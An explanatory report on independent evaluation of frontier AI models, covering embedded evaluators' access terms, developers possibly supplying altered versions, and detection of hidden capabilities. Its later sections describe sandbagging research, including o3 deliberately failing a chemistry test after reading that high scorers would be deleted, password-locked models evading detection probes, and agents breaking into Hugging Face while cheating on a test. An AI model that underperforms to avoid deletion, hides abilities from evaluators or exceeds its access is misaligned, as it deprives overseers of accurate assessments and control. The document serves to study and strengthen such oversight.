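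The rule about unapproved employees probably does more damage. If an engineer tried to report an altered version to the embedded evaluators, OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it got underway. He might still use a legal whistleblowing channel, but the evaluators would be of little help to him.

### Publishing what employees say

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo, "We trained the copy you tested in June to do badly at biology." Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The agreement calls OpenAI's formal confirmation an attestation, which is unrelated to hardware attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions.

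That is a reasonable way to keep rumors out of a public report, and the engineer's claim could still come out. His tip would tell Apollo which checkpoint to examine, and the training data might then prove the claim without his testimony. The tip would be much less useful if the selected material didn't include that data. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and they couldn't tell whether it was true but embarrassing, or false.

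A formal confirmation would also serve as a written assurance, which a regulator could later check.

### Redactions

An evaluator could discover an altered version and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company. The rules on publication have varied a great deal, even within a few months:

| Engagement | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | Nothing independently about redactions |
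| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment findings, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | METR said that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

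Apollo's terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot and of the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions. If Apollo found that OpenAI had supplied a weakened copy, OpenAI could ask it to remove the technical details but couldn't object merely because the finding was embarrassing. A company might still argue that the existence of a second, stronger model was confidential.

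Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. That list could be informative, since an evaluator who asked for a checkpoint's history and didn't get it could say so there. But a finding that waited for the report might come out after the model's release. GovAI wants clear escalation mechanisms so that evaluators know whom to warn about urgent findings.

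### The pledge of employee-like access

Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. This is a serious gap for an evaluator trying to detect an altered model, because employees would probably use Slack to discuss which checkpoint to send.

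Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose four good partners, but says their access is "nothing like employee level". He also complains that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the White House accord, but it worries him that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

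Some of the criticism comes from people who recently worked on safety at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni said that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, even though Altman had promised far more. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a site that hosts AI models while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back.

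According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had fired both men and a third safety researcher, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. They may therefore have a grievance, but they also knew what an employee could see. Mowshowitz points out that the firings, justified or not, might discourage other staff from speaking openly to assessors.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

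Nobody has agreed on a standard, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic says much the same about access, reporting and funding. This fairly explains why the four agreements differ in length and detail. It is a weaker excuse for falling short of the pledge, because "employee-like" is already a standard that OpenAI can apply. An employee studying a model's behaviour wouldn't normally need approval to talk to the colleague who trained it. OpenAI also had proposals to work from. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

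### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has gone further, at least with METR, by giving a six-person METR team employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, from October 2026, collects security specialists' reactions to the arrangement. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models.

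The terms changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement. Their only source was Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They said they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the company's report cannot notice an altered model unless the company writes about it.

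METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it was also willing and able to publish a view Anthropic may not have wanted to hear, that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

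However, readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Under the summer terms at OpenAI, METR could not have disclosed this independently.

Employee-level access would probably let METR find an altered version if it looked for one. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 from outside before the model's September release, so it could compare the version it received then with Anthropic's records. Its published high-access work has instead been about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

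### Too much to read

Another worry about embedding is that evaluators may get inside the company and still produce little of use, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this can happen. Three outside researchers had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

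If the agents ran on the developer's own models, the evaluators would be relying on a model supplied by the company to help decide whether the company had supplied misleading models. They could use another developer's model instead, but the company would then have to expose its confidential records to a competitor's software.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that reading internal reviews, incident reports and test results would take up most of their time, and that problems would remain in the material they didn't get to. He contrasted this with large banks, which have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

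Krell is probably right about a general audit. Apollo's six people have perhaps 500 working days in total over four months, which is about 15 times what METR and Redwood had in the summer but still little for a company of OpenAI's size. Checking whether a supplied version was genuine is a much smaller job. It involves a few files, their training history and the settings on a server, and two people who knew where to look might finish in a week. They would need the freedom to examine anything they found relevant, though, because even a larger team limited to a list of approved documents might never find the evidence.

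### Trade secrets and dependence on the company

Developers have reason to worry about letting evaluators inside. Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each would like to know what the other is doing. Hackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

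GovAI argues that embedding evaluators can be safer than sending material out, because they work under the company's own security controls. OpenAI's devices that never left the building are an example. Apollo Research suggests that an evaluator can also keep what she saw private and publish only her conclusion. This works very well for questions about a model's identity, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from a statement like "The version we tested had the same weights as the version on sale."

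Evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. An evaluator who runs private biology questions on a company laptop may be revealing them to the developer. It would be safer to run those tests elsewhere, perhaps in a secure enclave, and use the time inside the company to check what the developer supplied.

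Independence is the harder problem, because the pressure to stay on good terms with the company grows as evaluators get deeper access. An evaluator who loses an interface to one model can still test others, but being removed from the company ends the whole project. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report on the Hugging Face incident, argued that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it and limit the evaluators' access afterwards. That goes too far, since METR's November review of Anthropic was not flattering.

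An evaluator's funding affects its independence from the developer. METR refuses even donations from frontier AI companies' employees. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating after a dispute with any one developer. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

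According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test. Goodfire's case is less clear. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, but Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic wouldn't pay them a fee, but it would still decide whether to invite them back.

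## Whether developers have supplied misleading versions

How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how often developers cheat. If an identity test detects 77% of substituted models and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, most of the models it flags will be genuine when one supplied version in a hundred is a substitute, but about 63% will be substitutes when one in ten is. Disclosure rules work best if most differences between versions are mistakes or ordinary updates, whereas people who want hidden questions or cryptographic proof expect at least some developers to lie.

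The known incidents are few, and the two with the strongest evidence of intent don't involve AI models at all.

### Volkswagen's test mode

US emissions law uses the term "defeat device" for equipment that makes a vehicle cleaner in a test than on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines it as anything that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* defines it more precisely for heavy-duty engines, as a device that makes the controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions such as conditions that the official test already substantially includes.

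This definition compares normal use with the test, so a regulator can apply it without proving intent. When the EPA selects a design for investigation, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires the manufacturer to show that the design doesn't unnecessarily weaken the controls outside the test. A similar rule for AI would prohibit anything that made a model's dangerous abilities look weaker in an evaluation than in expected use. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 includes such a rule.

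Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they couldn't both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, so they used software to cheat. The official test runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software detected the sequence and switched the car into a mode that passed. On the road, it cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In 2014 the engineers improved the detection by using the angle of the steering wheel. They installed the change on cars already on the road through an update that Volkswagen said would improve durability and emissions.

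Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

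Both cars had passed the official test in a California laboratory, at 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The worst car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers had checked the cars and found no fault codes, and they had started each drive with a warm engine, which should have kept emissions down.

Regulators had been testing these cars for years. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that neither the checks manufacturers must run on cars after production nor the EPA's own spot checks had indicated a problem. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, but testing thousands in the same way would probably have missed the cheating too. The university's study was part of a wider investigation prompted by reports that some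 European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. Yacobucci also notes that a BMW in the study could meet the limits, so meeting them was technically possible.

The road tests didn't prove intent, because a fault could have produced the same numbers. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that suggested innocent mechanical problems. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. Its US penalties and settlements had by then reached about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars.

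The Volkswagen cars that were tested were the same as those on sale, so checking them against a published hash of the software would not have exposed the deception. The researchers caught it because anyone could obtain a car, and they tested theirs in conditions that the software didn't detect as a test. An outside AI evaluator can't obtain an unreleased model without the developer's help.

### Meta's advertisement searches

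In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year.

Regulators judged Meta's progress partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Internal documents obtained by Reuters show that Meta responded by identifying the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most when looking for scams (story published 31 December 2025; carried by Carrier Management, 2025, and Interaksyon, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026). Staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few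 months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the rule.

According to the documents, Meta staff wanted scam advertisements to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and later compiled keyword lists for other countries "to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that nothing about this was misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library.

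He has a point, since the deleted scams were really gone and searching popular terms is a sensible way to find more. But regulators were treating their searches as a sample of the whole platform, and Meta had removed scams from that sample. It is unclear how much worse the rest of the platform was.

An AI developer could do the same by logging an evaluator's questions and training the model to refuse those questions specifically. The supplied and deployed versions could be identical and the refusals genuine, but the result would overstate the model's safety on similar questions. Evaluators can check for this by asking new questions on the same subjects. Japanese regulators could also have tried unusual search terms, but the practice came to light through Meta's own documents.

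Outsiders often can't tell whether a change is deliberate. Godinot and colleagues mention an algorithm that changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, and errors in shared data that undermined published research. Both could have happened without bad faith.

### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The scores are now only of historical interest, but outsiders published unusually good records of how the announced and released versions differed.

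For the announcement, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles than the turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested the released model four months later. The results on the same 100 unpublished tasks come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

| Version | Setting | Score |
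|---|---|---|
| Preview | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released | Low effort | 41% |
| Released | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released | High effort | No valid score, because only 37 tasks returned an answer |

OpenAI disclosed most of what mattered. ARC Prize's December post gave the amount of computation and noted that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. In April, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released version could process images, had less computation available, had not been trained directly on the puzzles, and had been tuned further for chat and products. ARC Prize added a notice to its December post on the day of the release. Neither post contains evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead.

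Despite this disclosure, nobody outside OpenAI can say which change caused the drop. ARC Prize had not tested a copy of the preview without the puzzle training, so it couldn't separate the effect of that training from the effects of the other changes.

Missing answers complicate the comparison too. At medium effort, the released model answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's. At high effort, the model answered only 37 tasks and got about 30 of them (82%) right. With 63 answers missing, a complete run could have scored anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize expected it to score well below 82%, because easier tasks tended to return answers earlier. These results still leave open how much ability the released model had lost at its best.

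There was a more contentious gap on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when other models solved less than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version and published a score of about 10% on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

OpenAI had given some warning. Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana, and its research chief, Mark Chen, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Dataconomy, 2025). But most people remembered the higher score, much as they did with Llama 4 Maverick.

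Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations besides a change of model. OpenAI may have used a better harness, allowed more computation, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch AI's 290. If the 290 included all of those 180, the problem set can't be the whole explanation, because a model that solved a quarter of the 180 would have solved 45 problems, or at least 15.5% of the 290. The model had changed as well. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said that the released version had been optimised for cost and general usefulness.

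Results for o3-mini, a smaller model, suggest that a gap this wide can arise without a different version. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's claim of 32% for o3-mini at high effort with Epoch AI's result of 11%. Epoch AI suggested the same possible causes for this difference, but it had to guess because it wasn't involved in OpenAI's tests.

There was also a conflict of interest because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Many people learned this only after the December announcement. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned 300 questions and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them.

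Access to the solutions is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them. The obvious check is to compare a model's scores on the 50 withheld questions and the other 250. But with so few withheld questions, even scores of 10% on those and 25% on the rest would differ by only about 2.3 standard errors, and the comparison would miss any smaller gap.

### How likely deliberate tampering is

The cases differ a good deal in how long they took to come out:

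| Case | How it came out | Time taken | Evidence of intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Road tests, then an admission | More than six years | Guilty plea |
| Meta's advertisements | Internal documents | About a year | Documents state the aim, but Meta denies misleading anyone |
| o3 on ARC-AGI | OpenAI confirmed it | Four months | None shown |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Epoch AI ran its own test | Four months | None shown |
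| Llama 4 Maverick | Users ran the public weights | Days | Disputed |

None of the three AI cases involved a test for dangerous capabilities, where a developer gains if its model looks less capable. The reassuring view is that these cases reflect marketing and models changing before release, and are weak evidence about fraud in safety testing. The commercial hosts that failed identity tests also fit this view, since their incentive was to save money rather than to pass a safety test.

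Cheating on a safety test would also be risky. The developer would have to make a weaker copy, keep the people involved quiet, and sell the stronger model to millions of customers, any of whom might discover what it can do. Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests in roughly this way. A developer also has less need to cheat if it can get a reassuring result honestly, for example by offering an early checkpoint or only a few days of testing. This makes outright fraud less likely, but an evaluator may reach the wrong conclusion even without it.

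The history of car emissions casts doubt on how well the fear of exposure deters cheating. According to Yacobucci, the EPA has repeatedly found defeat devices since the 1970s. In 1998 Honda paid $267 million and Ford $7.8 million to settle such cases, and the agency accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines that year. It had accused Volkswagen in 1973. Some of these cases ended in settlements, so they don't all show deliberate fraud. But Volkswagen's engineers started work on their software after other manufacturers had paid large sums over defeat devices.

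People who worry more about tampering also argue that the incentives will change. A manufacturer can't sell a car in the United States until it passes the emissions test. Most AI developers still decide for themselves how to respond to a bad evaluation, so they gain less by cheating. If a regulator banned the release of any model above some score on a biology test, a developer whose model scored slightly too high would have much the same incentive to cheat as Volkswagen did. Stricter rules could therefore make tampering more common, which is an argument for introducing better checks alongside them.

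Their other argument is that people can count only the cases that come to light. Suppose outsiders have run *n* evaluations and nobody has exposed a doctored one. If a share *r* of evaluations are doctored and each has a probability *d* of coming to light, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1 - rd)^n.$$

If each misleading version had an 80% chance of being exposed, finding none in 100 evaluations would make any rate of misleading versions above about 4% implausible, because a higher rate would have led to at least one exposure more than 95% of the time. If the chance of exposure is only 10%, rates up to about 30% remain plausible. The two cases in the table with the best evidence of intent also took the longest to surface, which is some reason to expect a low chance of exposure. The official test had almost no chance of exposing a car that detected it.

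The calculation shows that the absence of exposed cases means little until someone knows how good evaluators are at noticing tampering. It doesn't show that tampering is common. Someone who treats the absence of exposed cases as a sign of good concealment could believe in almost any rate.

The AI cases are good reason to expect differences between versions, often not fully disclosed. They give very little basis for estimating how often developers deliberately weaken a model for a safety test, so it is as hard to support a confident claim that this almost never happens as a claim that it is routine.

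### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Evaluators could measure the chance of exposure, *d*. A developer could let a trusted third party replace the supplied version with a weakened copy in some evaluations, without telling the evaluators which. The share of weakened copies they noticed would estimate *d*, at least for that kind of alteration.

To estimate the rate of tampering, someone inside the company would have to check the records of evaluations chosen at random, not by the company. If 60 such checks found no undisclosed alteration and were thorough enough to catch one, the true rate would probably be below 5%. The estimate would cover only the developers that agreed to take part.

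Evaluators could also compare the two versions' scores across subjects, since honest changes to a model shouldn't depend on which tests matter for its release. If the supplied version trails the deployed one by about four points in mathematics, programming and general biology, a similar gap on questions about pathogens would suggest an early checkpoint. A 20-point gap on the pathogen questions alone, on a test that could have blocked the release, would be much harder to explain as an ordinary update. The developer might still have an innocent explanation, such as refusal training that it later relaxed, but it would have to show this with training records.

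Regulators could also compare results from before and after a threshold first becomes binding. If many models began to score just below it while the gaps between supplied and deployed versions widened, that would support the view that incentives drive tampering. If the gaps stayed the same, the reassuring view would be more plausible. Evaluators need to keep their questions, settings and answers from before the threshold takes effect to make this comparison.

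## Whether hidden capabilities can be found

An evaluator who has the right model still needs to find out whether it can do more than it shows. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this is difficult because sandbagging means performing below a true ability, and the evaluator may not know what that ability is.

### Trained and unprompted sandbagging

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers typical questions well. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it answer well without supplying the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a dictionary isn't. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. It is hard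 to prove that a model lacks a capability because someone may find such a prompt later.

In 2024 researchers began to build sandbagging models to test ways of exposing them. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) credits van der Weij and colleagues with first formalising sandbagging for AI. They showed that instructions or fine-tuning could make a model do badly on chosen tests while its general performance held up.

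Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which answer at full strength if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The researchers know the password, so they can measure how much ability the model is hiding. They tried to recover that ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of it in programming and mathematics, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

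This worked much less well when the researchers used poor examples, which were answers from a weaker model. The locked model then often stayed well below its full ability, no matter how many examples it was given. An evaluator testing for abilities beyond those of human experts may have no good answers to use as examples.

If the evaluator can recognise a good answer but not write one, she can use reinforcement learning, provided that the model occasionally succeeds. If it answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

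$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In one of their methods, Greenblatt and colleagues generated 640 answers per round. If *p*, the chance that an answer succeeds, is 1%, a round almost certainly contains a success to reward. If *p* is one in 100,000, 50 rounds together have only a 27% chance of containing one. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was hardly ever right.

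The password-locked models represent a developer who hides an ability, but a model can also underperform without anyone telling it to. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, took a chemistry test. A note in its files said that the developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Tice and colleagues got a similar result with Mistral Large on school mathematics, using a note that said a model that did too well would not be deployed.

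In both experiments the researchers gave the models a reason to fail. The results show that models can act on such a reason, but they don't show how often models find one in an ordinary evaluation.

An evaluator who sees only a wrong answer can't tell these cases apart, or distinguish either from the model not knowing the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer could also instil sandbagging by mistake, for instance by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressing it.

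A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it is underperforming on purpose. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers induced models to underperform, then replaced the reasoning that led to the wrong answer with ordinary reasoning. The models then nearly always answered correctly, so the original reasoning had caused the wrong answers. But a model that a developer has trained to fail on one subject may do so without reasoning about it, leaving no sign in the text. Reading the reasoning is therefore a better check on a model that decides to sandbag than on a dishonest developer. It also requires access to the raw text, which many developers don't show to customers.

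### The auditing games

The UK's AI Security Institute, working with the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the most thorough public test of detection methods. Taylor and colleagues divided researchers into two teams of three or four. The red team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities. The blue team had to work out which models hid abilities and on which tests, without knowing how many did or how the red team had made them.

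The rules were meant to make the game realistic. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when the red team supplied its password, which proved that it had the ability. An honest model could have odd habits but had to stay within five points of its original performance. The blue team had every model's weights and could compare each model with a weaker one it knew was honest. It wasn't allowed to compare the five models with one another, because a real evaluator usually has only one. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

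The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internals. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every honest one at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence. These were its estimates:

| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
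|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on the hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only one of the five models, Cedar, which was hiding the most capability. The team's estimates are probably more extreme than its actual beliefs, because the rules rewarded confidence.

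Five models are too few to show that the methods are worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues call the results worse than chance, and they are below the 2.5 models that coin tosses would get right on average. But coin tosses would also get one or none right 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time. The game does show how particular methods fail against people who are trying to defeat them.

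The blue team had done better in an easier trial game. It caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three honest ones. The red team had put in little effort, and its models sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. In the final game, the red team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model closely and gave some of the models distracting habits.

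### Outputs alone

Evaluators can read transcripts and try different prompts with only black-box access, though some of this work also requires control of the system prompt. These methods led to most of the false accusations.

The blue team used AI agents to look for suspicious mistakes in the transcripts. One agent argued that Baobab's 49.9% on the science questions was so close to half that the model might have calibrated its score. The team also found Yew suspicious because it kept repeating failed commands. Yew was a copy of the team's honest reference model, with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook ordinary weakness for concealment. An evaluator who judges a new model by its size or reputation could make the same mistake.

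Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts and looked for unusual jumps in the scores. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. But honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to what was normal. The team correctly suspected Oak after its score on the hacking exercises rose eight points, but Cedar improved less than some honest models. Asking the models to confess also failed.

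Clinical psychologists use another output-based check to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a four-option test will get about 25% right by guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who scores far below that must know many of the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions, a guesser would get 17 or fewer right only about 4% of the time.

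Checking for below-chance scores works only if the model deliberately picks wrong answers. When researchers told small models to underperform, the scores did not fall below chance. Llama-3-8B instead favoured particular answer positions, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Shuffling the options can expose that habit, but the paper acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest one. Cedar imitated a real weaker model, which would not be expected to score below chance.

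### Probes of internal activations

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. To train a probe, an evaluator needs white-box access or at least a developer willing to share the activations. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to act honestly from those of a model told to act dishonestly, hoping the dishonest pattern would reappear when a model sandbagged.

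The probes gave raised readings for Cedar on many tests. These readings were the best evidence anyone had in the first phase, but the blue team largely disregarded them. Later analysis confirmed that the readings were higher when Cedar was hiding its ability than when the password had unlocked it.

The team had reasons to distrust the probes. They also reacted to double negatives, a habit that the red team had given Baobab and Oak partly to set off the probes. Maple's readings looked high because the team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and they no longer stood out against a larger set. On Oak, the probes failed to respond even when the team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored them. An evaluator in the same position would have one alarming reading and no reliable way to tell which of these explanations applied.

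After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging. These did about as well as the deception probes and still missed Oak. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features looked suspicious, including one for acknowledging incorrect information. But in one honest model, the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything, so this method might have led to false accusations too. The researchers already knew the answers when they ran these checks.

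The doubt remains in more recent research. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues showing that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. An evaluator may therefore have to revalidate a probe that worked on one supplied version before using it on the next, which requires finding examples where she knows the new model isn't sandbagging.

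### Training on one example

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a question from the actual test, repeatedly trained each suspect model on that transcript, and kept the version that improved most. This requires access to either the model's weights or a fine-tuning interface.

Training on one example restored full performance in every model that was hiding it. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the blue team changed its estimate from 25% to 96%. The team would probably have caught Oak too, but it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

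However, honest models also improved. Baobab, one of them, gained ten points on the science questions, so the team continued to accuse it. The trusted reference model gained ten points on some of the reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, nearly every model approached a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves.

Even for a sandbagging model, the size of the gain from training can be misleading. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, far less than training did. Training must therefore have raised Oak's score above its unlocked level, and it might have improved an honest model's score too.

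Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. Suppose a model scores 30% on a dangerous task and 45% after training on one example. To accuse the developer, an evaluator has to show that the extra 15 points were hidden, rather than learned from the example or poorly elicited by the first test. But the evaluator can use the 45% to estimate what the model could do for an attacker, whatever caused the rise. Even if the model wasn't sandbagging, the training gives a better estimate in exchange for some computing time.

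The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways. Detection also matters for trust in the developer, because a regulator can't punish a false assurance if the only evidence is a performance gain that an honest model might also have shown.

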